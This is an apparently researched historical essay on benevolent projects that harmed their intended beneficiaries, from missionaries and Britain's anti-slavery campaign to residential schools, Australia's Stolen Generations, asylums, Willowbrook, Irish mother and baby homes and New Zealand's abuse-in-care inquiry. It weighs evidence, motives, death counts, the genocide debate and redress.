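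Governments could also choose which missionaries to help. Majeke says Somerset wanted them to act as recruiting agents, and was displeased when one failed to produce a quota of Griqua men to fight the Xhosa. Somerset appointed a missionary of his own to the Xhosa chief Ngqika, and refused to let the Society's men into Namaqualand. A governor in this position can make use of sincere missionaries without corrupting them, by giving permits and money only to those whose plans suit him. Leopold similarly flattered intellectuals while they were useful.

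Beliefs can also be sincere and suit the economy of their time. The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it no longer suited capitalism. Ross rejects this because slavery was still thoroughly profitable. He prefers an explanation associated with David Brion Davis, which connects abolition to a capitalist way of thinking about labour. Davis points out that this does not reduce abolition to the interests of businessmen, most of whom detested abolitionists. Philip, who quoted Adam Smith at length, thought people were free when they could work for whoever paid most. He seems to have held this view sincerely, and it suited employers who needed workers.

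### What would count as a test

One way to test benefactors' sincerity is to see what they will give up. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the most impressive example. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count an action as costly and moral only if a state justifies it on moral grounds and it causes the state's citizens a net loss of wealth, lives or security. Many or most citizens should know about the loss, and the action's strongest supporters must bear some of it.

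Shortly before Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, British ships carried about half of all the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the trade, at home and then abroad, cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mainly of disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in development aid between 1975 and 1996, not counting aid tied to purchases from the donor.

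Kaufmann and Pape looked for a hidden benefit to Britain and didn't find one. The naval bases in West Africa had almost no other use, and the hoped-for growth of trade in other African goods didn't happen. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main factor in support for keeping them.

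But only a small part of the 1.8 percent was spent on helping Africans. The navy, the diplomacy and the legal work cost 0.05 percent of national income a year. Most of the rest was lost business, and the largest single item, at 0.55 percent, was the slave trade itself, including supplies to slave traders. Giving up the profits of a crime is not a gift to its victims, though it does take some conviction to do so while competitors carry on. The total also includes £20 million in compensation for emancipation, which went to the planters, not to the people they had enslaved.

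It is also unclear how far the sacrifice was for the slaves' sake. The core supporters were Protestants outside the Church of England who wanted to reform England, and who saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish the country. Kaufmann and Pape think "cultural imperialism" describes the supporters' antislavery programme better than concern for others. States may also make sacrifices to protect their reputation. *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind* argues that moral prestige explains why Britain also made sacrifices to act against the Barbary pirates, who enslaved Christian Europeans. Sacrifice is good evidence of strong conviction, but the conviction may be about people's own souls or their country's reputation.

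Kaufmann and Pape also chose Britain's campaign because it was the most extreme case, and they know of no other clear example of a state making a large sacrifice on moral grounds. It is therefore a poor guide to the average empire. The campaign may show that states can make such sacrifices, but the lack of other examples suggests that they seldom do.

Private letters are another place to look for motives, because people have less reason to pose in them. Leopold's remark about the cake is damaging because he made it in a letter to one of his own diplomats, not in a public appeal. Much less evidence survives for Philip, because a fire in Johannesburg destroyed his private papers in 1931. Historians must rely on people who read them before the fire, such as W. M. Macmillan, who admired Philip. Ross doubts that the lost correspondence with Cropper would have explained much, because the two men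 understood each other too well to need to set out their deeper reasons.

What benefactors do when their interests diverge from the recipients' can be more revealing. Leopold clearly fails this test, since he granted the rubber concessions to profit from rising prices. Britain's record is mixed. From 1835 to 1846 its consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra because import duties favoured sugar grown by free workers. Parliament then equalized the duties, which let in slave-grown sugar on the same terms, but four years later it defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron.

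Philip's record is mixed too. Early on, according to Majeke, he offered to clear a mission station of "vagrants" who wouldn't go out to work for neighbouring farmers. He later opposed the farmers and the government, and suffered somewhat for it. But he never thought he had to choose between the Khoikhoi and the British Empire, because he believed freedom would be good for both.

The missionaries who gave Morel evidence against the Congo Free State had to choose between the state and the villagers, and they sided with the villagers. Leopold complained that English missionaries were behaving very badly towards his state, in a letter described in Inanna Rare Books' *Diplomatic Relations (3 items)*.

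### What an answer would settle

Suppose Philip's papers had survived the fire and proved that he cared only about the welfare of the Khoikhoi. Historians would think better of him, but the Khoikhoi would still have been landless after 1828 and subject to a labour law that treated a broken contract as a crime.

Suppose instead that a letter proved de Laveleye and every other humanitarian around Leopold had been in on the scheme. What happened in the Congo would be just as terrible, but we would learn almost nothing about kindness from it, because nobody in the scheme would have been kind. The more self-interest explains a case, the less it shows about what happens when powerful benefactors really do care. The Congo is already weak evidence because the pursuit of profit produced the rubber quotas, although humanitarian feeling gave Leopold's project its good name.

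The Cape code of 1809 is a better case. Ross says that it was meant to save the Khoikhoi from murderous treatment by Dutch farmers, and that it may well have reduced the violence by bringing their exploitation within the law. But the same rules made it very hard for the Khoikhoi to leave the farms. Philip fought those rules on their behalf for years, though he had his own firm idea of what they should do with their freedom.

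## What did residential schools do to the children they were meant to help?

The people who ran residential schools in Canada and the United States had custody of the children they wanted to improve, sometimes for most of their childhood, whereas John Philip could only argue for his idea of what the Khoikhoi should become.

Many Indigenous families wanted schools. When First Nations in western Canada negotiated treaties over their land in the 1870s, they asked for farm supplies and training so that they could support themselves as the old economy disappeared. The Cree chief Ahtahkakoop said that his people could learn "the ways of living that made the white man strong". The treaties promised schools on the reserves, or teachers. The fullest account of what happened next is the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future*, which summarizes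 an inquiry that former pupils won in a legal settlement. The commissioners note that neither side proposed residential schools during the treaty talks. The government then failed to build many of the schools it had promised, so parents who wanted their children to learn to read often had to send them away.

### How Canada filled its schools

Churches already ran a few boarding schools for Indigenous children when Canada became a country in 1867. The federal government opened its first large one in 1883, and by 1930 there were eighty schools. The government provided most of the money, while Catholic and Protestant churches hired the staff and ran the schools until 1969. The last ones closed in the late 1990s. The government estimates that at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children attended. The model came from the reformatories that Britain and Canada had built for the children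 of the urban poor, not from the boarding schools where rich families sent their sons.

Ministers told Parliament why they thought day schools were inadequate. In 1883 the prime minister, John A. Macdonald, said that a child who lived at home would only become "a savage who can read and write", while children sent away would acquire "the habits and modes of thought of white men". His public works minister made the same case and hoped the children would pick up only the good tastes of civilized people. Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official at Indian Affairs, said in 1920 that the policy would continue "until there is not a single Indian in Canada that has not been absorbed".

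Officials had other motives. One observed that a tribe was unlikely to cause serious trouble while the government had its children. The Commission also thinks the government wanted to end its treaty obligations and control the land, since a people who no longer existed could not hold it to the treaties or claim the land.

Attendance was officially voluntary at first. From 1894 a local official could send to residential school any child between six and sixteen whom he judged badly cared for or badly educated, and in 1920 Parliament allowed the government to compel any First Nations child to attend. Even parents who enrolled a child willingly may not have realized that the admission form made the principal the child's guardian and that only the department could then discharge the child. In 1892 the government's own lawyers had advised that the form did not justify seizing a runaway against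 the parents' wishes.

When a father came to the Kuper Island school in British Columbia in 1904 to fetch his daughter, the principal told him the government would decide when she left. He answered, "I am the father of this child", and took her home. But in 1937 a father who refused to return his son to a school in Manitoba went to jail for ten days.

The schools never took all Indigenous children. In 1944–45 they held about 31 percent of those of school age. Before 1920, so many parents refused to enrol their children that several schools had to close.

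### Pratt and the American schools

In the United States, Congress began paying missionaries to "civilize" Native Americans in 1819. The most influential school was the one that Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer, opened in an old barracks at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 1879. Canadian officials studied the American schools before opening their own.

In 1892 Pratt told a conference of charity workers in Denver that he agreed, in one sense, with the saying that the only good Indian is a dead one. "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man," he said. Pratt thought of himself as the Indians' friend, though people usually quote this line as an expression of hatred. Unlike many of his contemporaries, who thought Native Americans were inferior by birth, he believed that their children were born equal to white children and that upbringing made all the difference. But he took equality to mean that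 a Lakota child could become just like a white Pennsylvanian, so he saw the child's language, religion and family only as obstacles. In the same speech he said that slavery, horrible as it was, had concealed a great blessing for Black Americans because it brought them into civilization, and thinking this way would have made it hard for him to notice when his own school was doing harm.

In 1891, two years before it passed the ration law, Congress authorized federal officials to enforce school attendance. Soldiers were already doing so. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report Vol. II* (Newland, 2024), from the first federal inquiry into the schools, describes troops entering a Hopi community in Arizona in December 1890 and taking 104 children to a boarding school. Four years later, cavalry returned and arrested 19 Hopi leaders who had refused to send more children. The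 government held them on Alcatraz Island, more than a thousand miles from home, until September 1895.

Newland lists 417 federal boarding schools in 37 states or territories between 1819 and 1969. To be on the list, a school had to be open before 1969, house its pupils, teach them formally and receive federal support. Another 1,025 institutions, including day schools, orphanages and church boarding schools without federal support, did not meet these criteria. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024) puts federal spending at more than $23.3 billion in 2023 dollars, a figure that also covers similar institutions and related policies.

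### A pupil's day

Schools usually cut a new pupil's hair, took their clothes and replaced their name within a few days. Luther Standing Bear, a Lakota boy who arrived at Carlisle in 1879, later described how a teacher gave him a pointer and had him choose an English name from a blackboard he couldn't read.

Louise Moine, who attended the Qu'Appelle school in Saskatchewan in the early twentieth century, remembered kneeling to pray as soon as the bell woke her and going to Mass at seven. At most Canadian residential schools, pupils spent half the day in class and half at work. Officials called the work vocational training, but much of it was farming, laundry and cleaning, because the government had hoped the schools would support themselves. Gilbert Wuttunee, a pupil at Battleford, Saskatchewan, said he never had another full day of school after he turned nine. In 1935 a laundry machine at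 Qu'Appelle crushed Florence McLeod's hand, and she lost several fingers. A similar accident had injured her father when he was a pupil there.

The teaching was poor. Between 1940 and 1960, about 41 percent of each year's first-grade pupils failed to move up to second grade. The department had trouble attracting qualified teachers because it paid so little.

Most schools tried to stamp out Indigenous languages. Staff strapped children who spoke them, cropped their hair or washed their mouths out with soap. One boy at Fort Albany, Ontario, said he was punished for writing in Cree in his own notebook. Losing their language also made it harder for children to get help. John Kistabish left his school in Quebec speaking French and no longer speaking Algonquin. His parents didn't understand French, so he couldn't tell them that someone at the school had abused him. Practice varied, though, and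 in 1898 the Anglican school at Onion Lake was teaching children to read and write Cree.

Hunger was one of former pupils' most common memories. In 1937 Indian Affairs paid an average of $180 a year for each pupil, while the Manitoba School for the Deaf spent about $642. Some schools sold butter and cream from their own cows and gave the children the skimmed milk. Around 1939, an official found that the cook at a school in Kenora, Ontario, was selling bread to the pupils. When the official asked whether the children got enough at meals, she said yes, "but they were always hungry". In 1928 the Meriam Report, a survey for the US government, found that American boarding schools spent about eleven cents a day on food for each child, and called the children's care "grossly inadequate".

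Discipline was harsher than most Canadians would have accepted for their own children. In 1895 a federal agent, D. L. Clink, removed a bruised runaway from the Red Deer school in Alberta and reported that the teacher's conduct wouldn't be tolerated "in a white school for a single day". In 1907 an inspector at the Mohawk Institute in Ontario found two cells, where staff locked up runaways for a week at a time. At least 33 children in Canada died after running away, mostly from exposure.

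Sexual abuse was widespread. Grollier Hall, a residence in the Northwest Territories, employed at least one dormitory supervisor in every year from 1958 to 1979 who was later convicted of abusing pupils. By January 2015, people had filed 37,951 claims for physical or sexual abuse under Canada's settlement, equal to about 48 percent of the number of former pupils eligible to claim. A claim isn't a finding of guilt, and a few claimants had never been pupils, but the count also leaves out everyone who died before May 2005.

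Principals tried to choose whom pupils married. Indian Affairs believed that paying for a girl's education gave it a say in her marriage, and feared that a husband who hadn't been to school would draw her back to the old ways. In 1936 one principal kept sixteen-year-olds at school so that he could marry them off as they left.

Children could rarely object to any of this through official channels. In 1957 the principal of a Saskatchewan school gave his pupils' opposition to government policy as the reason he couldn't have a student council. "In so far as the Indian understands the department's policy," he wrote, "he is against it."

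### How many children died

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada counted 3,201 reported deaths of residential school pupils from 1867 to 2000, and could identify 2,040 of the children by name. About three-quarters of the deaths occurred before 1940. Tuberculosis caused nearly half of the deaths for which records gave a cause. In the early 1940s, pupils died at 4.9 times the rate of school-age children in Canada generally.

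That comparison doesn't show how many pupils would have lived if they had never gone to school, because Indigenous children who stayed at home were also dying at high rates, on crowded reserves with poor food and water. But the schools did make the epidemic worse by crowding sick and healthy children into badly ventilated dormitories, as the department's chief medical officer, Peter Bryce, had warned in 1907. Because the government paid a fixed sum per pupil, principals also had a reason to admit children who were already ill.

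The true number of deaths is certainly higher than 3,201. Officials destroyed 200,000 Indian Affairs files between 1936 and 1944, and the commissioners found deaths in church records that nobody had reported to the government. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which took over the research, had counted about 4,200 deaths by 2019, according to Windspeaker's *Ceremony returns thousands of children home by making their names public* (2019). Its staff have since examined about 2.2 million more records, and its *Honouring a sacred commitment* announced 1,143 newly verified names in September 2025. These names can't simply be added to the earlier count, because some of the children may already be in it as unnamed deaths. The centre's *Names will continue to be added* reports that researchers have also told a Senate committee about deaths missing from the centre's register.

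For the United States, Newland confirms at least 973 deaths at the federal schools on his list. In December 2024 the Washington Post published a count of 3,104 deaths at boarding schools between 1828 and 1970. Both figures are minimums, and they depend heavily on which records people search. The historian Preston McBride found more than a thousand deaths at just four schools and has suggested, by extrapolation, that the total could be as high as 40,000.

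### What former pupils valued

Lorraine Arbez, who worked at the Qu'Appelle school in the 1950s, said of the children, "my aim was to do something good with them", and there is no reason to doubt her. Former pupils disagree about the schools, and some have mixed feelings about their own time there. Noel Starblanket, a pupil at Qu'Appelle, said that staff constantly slapped him on the side of the head and that a teacher broke his nose. He also said that he had some good moments there, especially in sport, which kept him going.

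Some former pupils have much warmer memories. John Amagoalik, an Inuit pupil at the Churchill Vocational Centre in Manitoba in the 1960s, wrote that its excellent teachers treated pupils as equals, which he found liberating. David Simailak fondly remembered spelling competitions and a trip to Montreal for the 1967 world's fair. Grandin College, a Catholic school in the Northwest Territories, educated many of the region's later leaders.

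This testimony is weaker evidence for the residential school policy than it looks, though it would be wrong to dismiss it as a product of indoctrination. Another pupil at Churchill recalled that he and his friends could speak their own language everywhere except in class and with some of the staff. Pupils there praised good teaching from people who respected them, and by then the school had dropped much of what Macdonald had thought essential. Madeleine Dion Stout did well at the Blue Quills school in Alberta, but she credited her parents, her grandfather and the old people on her reserve.

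The witnesses are also not a random sample. Pupils who died can't testify, and people with happier memories may see less reason to come forward, or may worry about seeming to excuse what happened to their friends. So the testimony can show the range of experiences but not how common each one was.

Schooling could also cut children off from their culture, a loss that is hard to measure. Walkie Charles, a Yup'ik survivor of a boarding school in Alaska, went on to teach at a university. He told Schafer and Bennett-Begaye (2026), in *Advocates, legislators urge passage of boarding school healing bill*, that he knows his language but not his culture. When his students asked about parts of his culture, he had to tell them that he was away at boarding school when he should have been learning it.

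### Australia and Greenland

Australian governments adopted a similar policy through their protection laws. From about 1910 to 1970, officials and missions took Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families and placed them in institutions or with white families. They especially sought children of mixed descent. In 1937 a conference of officials declared that the destiny of such people lay in their "ultimate absorption" into the white population. From 1915, the Aborigines Protection Board in New South Wales could take a child without proving neglect to a court.

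*Bringing Them Home*, the 1997 report of a national inquiry, estimated that officials had removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children over those decades. These children are now known as the Stolen Generations. The range is wide because the records are poor. The historian Robert Manne later argued for a figure near the lower end, around 20,000 to 25,000 children. Another historian, Keith Windschuttle, thinks there were far fewer, and that officials mostly acted for ordinary reasons such as neglect or the death of parents. Some removals surely had such reasons, but they don't explain why officials were particularly interested in children with a white parent or grandparent. Prime Minister Kevin Rudd apologized in 2008. Compensation has come mostly from separate schemes, and Western Australia announced one only in 2025.

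The Greenland case was tiny by comparison. In 1951 the Danish authorities, with help from Save the Children, took 22 Inuit children to Denmark to raise them as Danish speakers who would return and help modernize Greenland. The organizers had wanted orphans but also took children with living parents. Helene Thiesen, who was seven at the time, told the BBC in 2015 that her mother had refused twice. The visitors kept pressing and promised that Helene would be away for only six months and would have a good future, so her mother agreed.

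Danish families adopted six of the children. The other 16 came back in 1952, but they went to an orphanage in Nuuk rather than to their families, and they had to speak Danish there. On the quayside, Thiesen ran to her mother and talked about everything she had seen. Her mother answered in Greenlandic, and Thiesen couldn't understand her.

These young children were in the care of a rich welfare state, with reputable charities involved, and no land was at stake in the scheme itself. They were supposed to become a bridge between two peoples, but many felt at home with neither. About half died as young adults. In 2022 Denmark's prime minister apologized in person to the six still alive, and the government paid each 250,000 kroner.

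### The dispute over unmarked graves

In May 2021 the Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation announced that ground-penetrating radar had found the remains of 215 children near the former Kamloops school in British Columbia. The news shocked Canada, and many outlets reported a "mass grave", which the First Nation had not claimed. Radar detects disturbed soil but can't show what is buried there. Within weeks the specialist who did the survey lowered the number to about 200 and called the sites probable burials that only digging could confirm. In 2024 the First Nation itself referred to them as anomalies.

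Critics argue, as the 2023 collection *Grave Error* does, that politicians and journalists treated an unverified survey as proof. They are right on that point. In 2023, a dig beneath a church beside the former Pine Creek school in Manitoba examined 14 anomalies and found no human remains.

The Commission compiled its death register from documents, years before the Kamloops survey, so questions about the survey don't justify treating the deaths themselves as a hoax, as some people do. It is also well established that schools buried children on their grounds. Indian Affairs generally refused to pay to send bodies home. During the influenza epidemic of 1918, the Red Deer school buried four pupils two to a grave to save money. When the Battleford school closed in 1914, its principal warned the department that stray cattle might overrun a cemetery holding 70 to 80 people, most of them former pupils.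 Archaeologists excavated more than 70 graves there in 1974.

Many families never learned that a child had died, according to the BBC's *Canada reveals names of 2,800 victims of residential schools*. When they heard the news from Kamloops, they had reason to suspect that their children were dead. Communities disagree about whether to dig, since some people want certainty and others don't want to disturb the dead. Outsiders who demand an excavation to settle an argument should probably leave that decision to the relatives.

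### "Cultural genocide" and "genocide"

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada called the policy "cultural genocide", which it defined as destroying the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. It distinguished this from mass killing. The term closely fits the officials' stated aims. Scott looked forward to a Canada without a single unabsorbed Indian, which meant the end of a people even though most of its members would still be alive.

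The drafters of the 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention considered including cultural genocide as a crime but decided not to. The convention does cover forcibly transferring a group's children to another group, if the person responsible intends to destroy the first group "in whole or in part".

The legal argument depends mostly on what "destroy" means. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that it means physical or biological destruction. On that reading, schools that set out to assimilate children were probably not genocidal, however many died from neglect, unless someone intended the deaths. The reply is that the clause on transferring children would make little sense if only killing counted, because transferred children remain alive. The court accepted in 2015 that taking a group's children can threaten its physical survival, because the group can no longer renew itself.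 But at any one time, most First Nations children in Canada were not in residential schools, and pupils generally went back to their communities, which weakens the comparison with a permanent transfer.

An Australian case shows how benevolence can matter in law. *Bringing Them Home* concluded that Australia's child removals were genocide under the child-transfer clause. The same year, in *Kruger v Commonwealth*, the High Court rejected a genocide claim over the law that had authorized removals in the Northern Territory. The court reasoned in part that the law required officials to use their powers in the interests of Aboriginal people, so it didn't authorize acts intended to destroy them. Under this reasoning, a government that sincerely thinks a people would be better off absorbed is harder to convict than one that hates them, even if both take the same children.

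In October 2022, Canada's House of Commons unanimously called on the government to recognize what happened in the schools as genocide. This was a political statement, not a legal ruling. In May 2026, the Permanent Peoples' Tribunal, which activists and jurists run without any state's authority, held hearings in Montreal. Its judgement, *57th Session on Missing and Disappeared Indigenous Children and Unmarked Graves* (2026), examines Canada's conduct under the law of genocide and crimes against humanity but has no legal force.

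"Cultural genocide" seems the safer term for the policy as a whole, because it rests on what officials said they were doing. People who accept all the facts about the schools can still disagree about whether "genocide" also applies, because the interpretation of the Genocide Convention is unsettled.

### Redress by December 2026

Canada has done the most to make amends. Former pupils sued, and a settlement that took effect in 2007 paid them C$10,000 for the first year they attended and C$3,000 for each further year, with separate compensation for abuse. In all, 78,748 people qualified for the attendance payments. The government apologized in 2008, and Pope Francis apologized in 2022. In 2023 a court approved a further C$2.8 billion settlement with 325 First Nations for the collective loss of language and culture.

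In the United States, Newland recommended that the government apologize, return children's remains and school sites to tribes, and pay to repair the damage. President Joe Biden apologized in October 2024. The following year, the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had cut at least $1.6 million from projects to preserve boarding school records and testimony.

The main proposal before Congress is the Truth and Healing Commission on Indian Boarding School Policies Act. It would set up a commission to investigate the schools, hold public hearings for survivors and recommend further action, according to the United Church of Christ's *Tell Congress to Pass the Truth and Healing Commission*. The church's predecessors ran some of the schools. In September 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress also introduced a resolution for a week of remembrance, according to Representative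 Sharice Davids' *Davids, Cole Introduce Bipartisan Resolution Honoring Survivors of Indian Boarding Schools* (2026).

On December 1, 2026, survivors stood outside the Capitol and asked Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. Schafer and Bennett-Begaye quote one of them, Ramona Klein of the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa: "I am at the end of my life." If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

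## How did asylums and care homes founded to help people come to harm them?

Residential schools mostly took children whose families wanted to raise them. Asylums and care homes are a harder case, because many of the people inside did need help, and the founders were often trying to rescue them from something worse.

### Cure through kindness

In March 1790 a young Quaker widow named Hannah Mills entered the York Asylum in northern England, suffering from what doctors called melancholy. Local Quakers tried to visit her, but the asylum turned them away. She died six weeks later, and nobody ever explained her death. William Tuke, a Quaker merchant, set out to create a more humane place and opened the York Retreat in 1796.

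The Retreat had about thirty patients at first. Staff used no chains and kept other restraints to a minimum. Patients gardened, sewed, went for walks and dressed up for tea with the superintendent. In Paris, the physician Philippe Pinel and Jean-Baptiste Pussin, a former hospital patient who had become a ward supervisor, were doing something similar. Tuke's grandson Samuel called the method *moral treatment*, a phrase he borrowed from French. "Moral" here referred more to emotions and self-esteem than to right and wrong.

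This was a great improvement for anyone who would otherwise have spent years in irons, but it was still help on the benefactor's terms. Samuel Tuke compared patients to children, and he thought their wish to be well regarded would control them better than fear. The philosopher Michel Foucault later argued that the Retreat had merely replaced chains with guilt. His criticism has some merit, though most patients would surely have preferred guilt to being chained.

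Thomas Story Kirkbride, another Quaker, ran a hospital for the insane in Philadelphia and designed buildings to suit the method. His 1854 plan set the wings back in steps on either side of a central block, so that every ward had light, fresh air and a view. Staff sorted patients by how disturbed they were, and one physician controlled everything from the diet to the heating. Kirkbride wanted no more than 250 patients in a hospital, so that the physician could know them all. American states built dozens of hospitals on his plan.

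Some superintendents reported curing 80 or 90 percent of recent cases. In the 1870s their colleague Pliny Earle went through the figures and found that they had counted recoveries rather than people, so a patient who relapsed and returned several times could count as several cures.

### How cure became custody

In *The Discovery of the Asylum* (1971), the historian David Rothman asked why Americans of the 1820s and 1830s suddenly began putting criminals, orphans, the poor and the mentally ill into institutions. He thought that generation feared its society was breaking down, and hoped that strictly ordered institutions could repair the damage disorder had done to people. The methods were "work, routine and isolation", as Scott-Klecker puts it in a review of the book. Rothman objected that earlier historians, who had credited the growth of human kindness, made the asylum look like an inevitable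 step forward, when it was "the invention of one generation" and only one of several possible responses.

Asylums shifted from curing patients to confining them in large part because patients who recovered went home and the others stayed. If a hospital with 250 beds admits a hundred people a year, and ten of them never get well enough to leave, those long-term patients will fill every bed within 25 years, ignoring deaths, even though the hospital has succeeded with nine people out of ten.

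Local officials made this worse by sending people whom nobody else would house, such as old people with dementia. Legislators found it cheaper to enlarge a hospital than to build another, and in 1866 the superintendents' own association raised its recommended limit from 250 patients to 600. At that size, a physician could no longer know every patient. With fewer attendants for each patient, staff came to use the daily routine to keep the ward quiet, and they went back to using restraints. By then families, courts and towns relied on having somewhere to send people, so asylums stayed open even after their original justification was gone.

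Rothman's second book, *Conscience and Convenience*, continues the story to 1965. Reformers after 1900 knew that the asylums had failed and proposed alternatives such as outpatient clinics. Administrators adopted whatever made their own work easier, and in Rothman's telling, their convenience usually prevailed over the reformers' moral aims. Holmes warns in a review of the book that Rothman's cynical tone may infuriate people.

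Another historian, Gerald Grob, thought Rothman overstated the role of social control. He believed the founders were sincere, and that most of the harm came from the build-up of chronic patients and the way governments paid for them. A psychiatrist who had once attributed the premise of Rothman's *The Discovery of the Asylum* to antipsychiatric bias reviewed the book some thirty years after it appeared, and was surprised to agree with many of its conclusions. Rothman and Grob disagree about the founders' motives much more than about what went wrong on the wards. Grob's account is more troubling for benefactors, because in it an asylum can become harmful without anyone intending it.

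### Willowbrook

New York State opened Willowbrook State School on Staten Island in 1947 for children with intellectual disabilities. Doctors then commonly advised parents to send these children away, and many parents believed the state would provide care and training they could not. The state had designed the school for 4,000 people, but by 1965 it held 6,000, which made it the largest institution of its kind in the country. Senator Robert F. Kennedy called it a "snake pit" after visiting that year.

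Hepatitis spread easily because the children lived packed together in filth and many could not use a toilet. From 1956 the paediatrician Saul Krugman deliberately infected some newly admitted children to study the disease. He kept them in a separate unit that was cleaner and better staffed than the rest of the school. He argued that nearly all new arrivals would catch hepatitis anyway, that it was usually mild in young children, and that their parents had consented. The research was valuable because it helped to show that there were two kinds of hepatitis and contributed to a vaccine against one of them.

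But the infections were inevitable only because the state had crowded the children together and failed to keep them clean, conditions that Krugman took as given. The parents' consent was also weak. In 1964 the school stopped ordinary admissions because of crowding, but the research unit still had places, and some parents learned that a child could get in that way. A mother worn out by years of caring for a disabled child without help was hardly free to refuse.

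In January 1972 Michael Wilkins, a doctor whom Willowbrook had just fired after he helped parents organize, let the television reporter Geraldo Rivera into one of the buildings. Viewers saw naked children on the floor of a dark, bare ward. Another doctor, William Bronston, told Rivera that attendants had about three minutes to feed a child who needed twenty or thirty. Children fed that fast can inhale their food, and some died of pneumonia. Rivera also interviewed Bernard Carabello, who had spent eighteen years at the school because doctors had mistaken his cerebral palsy for an intellectual disability.

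Parents sued the state within weeks. In 1973 a federal judge held that residents had a right to protection from harm, but declined to find a constitutional right to treatment. The two sides settled in 1975 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. It banned seclusion, corporal punishment and medical experiments, and required the state to cut the school to 250 residents within six years and move everyone else to smaller homes in the community. The state missed the deadline, and Willowbrook closed in 1987.

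### Ireland's mother and baby homes

Ireland's institutions for unmarried mothers began with a plan to get women and babies out of the workhouses. The official Commission of Investigation into Mother and Baby Homes examined 14 mother and baby homes and four county homes (the workhouses' successors) from 1922 to 1998. About 56,000 mothers and 57,000 children passed through them. According to the commission's *Executive Summary* (2021), the stated mission of such homes was to promote reform and repentance. Their founders believed that an unmarried mother was in danger of becoming a prostitute, and that a period of prayer, housework and caring for her baby would save her. One government inspector also hoped the homes would reduce infanticide.

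About 9,000 of the children, or 15 percent, died. In some years of the 1930s and 1940s, more than 40 percent of babies in the homes died before their first birthday. The highest death rate Doherty reports in *Mother and baby homes report* is from Bessborough in County Cork, where 75 percent of the babies born or admitted in 1943 died in infancy.

Babies born outside marriage were more likely to die everywhere in Ireland, but in 1945–46 infants in the homes died at almost twice the national rate for such babies. The commissioners concluded that before 1960 the homes appeared to have significantly reduced children's chances of survival. Many of the deaths were probably preventable. During the war, the English city of Birmingham introduced measures aimed at babies of unmarried mothers, and their death rate fell below the average for all the city's infants.

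Irish homes were unusually large. Sean Ross and Castlepollard each held about 140 women in the early 1950s, while British homes in the late 1960s averaged 13. Infections spread more easily there, and the staff were too few and often unqualified. Government inspectors pressed for improvements, but the department did not enforce its own occupancy limits because that would have removed too many places. When it asked for a new Superior at Bessborough because of the infant death rate, the bishop of Cork denounced the request. Replacing the Superior took four years, during which many more infants died.

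The commissioners held the women's families and the fathers of their children mainly responsible for the women's harsh treatment. They called the homes a refuge, though sometimes "a harsh refuge", and found no evidence that church or state authorities had forced women to enter. Survivors were angry about this. The National Secular Society's *Irish mother and baby homes inflicted a "profound generational wrong"* (2021) quotes one group calling the report a "whitewash" and another saying it ignored an official policy of separating mothers from their babies.

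The finding about force is weaker than it sounds, because the commissioners also found that most of the women had no alternative, and a woman who entered freely might not have been able to leave. In the 1950s the archbishop of Tuam objected to moving a home to a busier site because only "strict supervision and boundary walls" kept many of the women from leaving. Local authorities paid the homes considerably more for a mother and child than the two could have received in welfare outside. Most unmarried mothers couldn't keep their babies without their families' help until an allowance for them began in 1973.

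The prime minister apologized the day after the report came out, as Meegan describes in *Another Dark Chapter from Ireland's Chequered Past* (2021). Fears that a disused septic tank at the Tuam home held the remains of nearly 800 children had prompted the inquiry, and excavation of the site began in 2025. A payment scheme opened in March 2024, but it excludes people who spent less than six months in a home as children. Take-up has been poor, and an advocate for survivors asks for an easier application process in The Irish Times' *Low take-up prompts calls for promotion of mother and baby home redress* (2026). Applications rose from 14 a week to 58 after an advertising campaign at the end of August 2026, according to the Tuam Herald's *Applications strong for Mother and Baby Institutions Payment Scheme* (2026). Still, only a quarter of eligible people had applied by mid-September, according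 to The Irish Times' *Applications by mother and baby home survivors for redress boosted* (2026). The government has estimated that about 34,000 people qualify, so at the new rate more than half will not have applied when the scheme closes in March 2029.

### New Zealand's inquiry into abuse in care

New Zealand investigated a much wider range of care, including children's homes, foster placements, psychiatric hospitals, disability institutions and church homes. The Abuse in Care Royal Commission of Inquiry heard from 2,329 survivors and made 138 recommendations in *Whanaketia* (2024). It estimates that around 510,000 people were in care between 1950 and 1999, and that up to 200,000 of them were abused or neglected. For 1950 to 2019, the estimates are 655,000 and up to 256,000. The original summary, preserved in Shaw, Erueti and colleagues' *Whanaketia* (2024), compared the 200,000 with the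 655,000, which made the proportion look smaller.

Consultants to the inquiry reached the high figures by applying rates of abuse from other studies to the number of people in care. When they started from known claims instead, they estimated between 36,000 and 65,000. Many victims never make a claim, so the second method must miss many people, but the true number could still be well below 200,000.

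The commissioners describe babies left in cots without anyone holding them, and adults locked in rooms without a toilet. Staff also used treatment as punishment. In the 1970s, a psychiatrist at the Lake Alice hospital gave children electric shocks for misbehaving. The authorities often targeted Māori children for removal. Staff treated these children more harshly in many places, and stopped them from using their language. Managers tended to treat complaints as employment problems, and many abusers moved to another post and continued the abuse.

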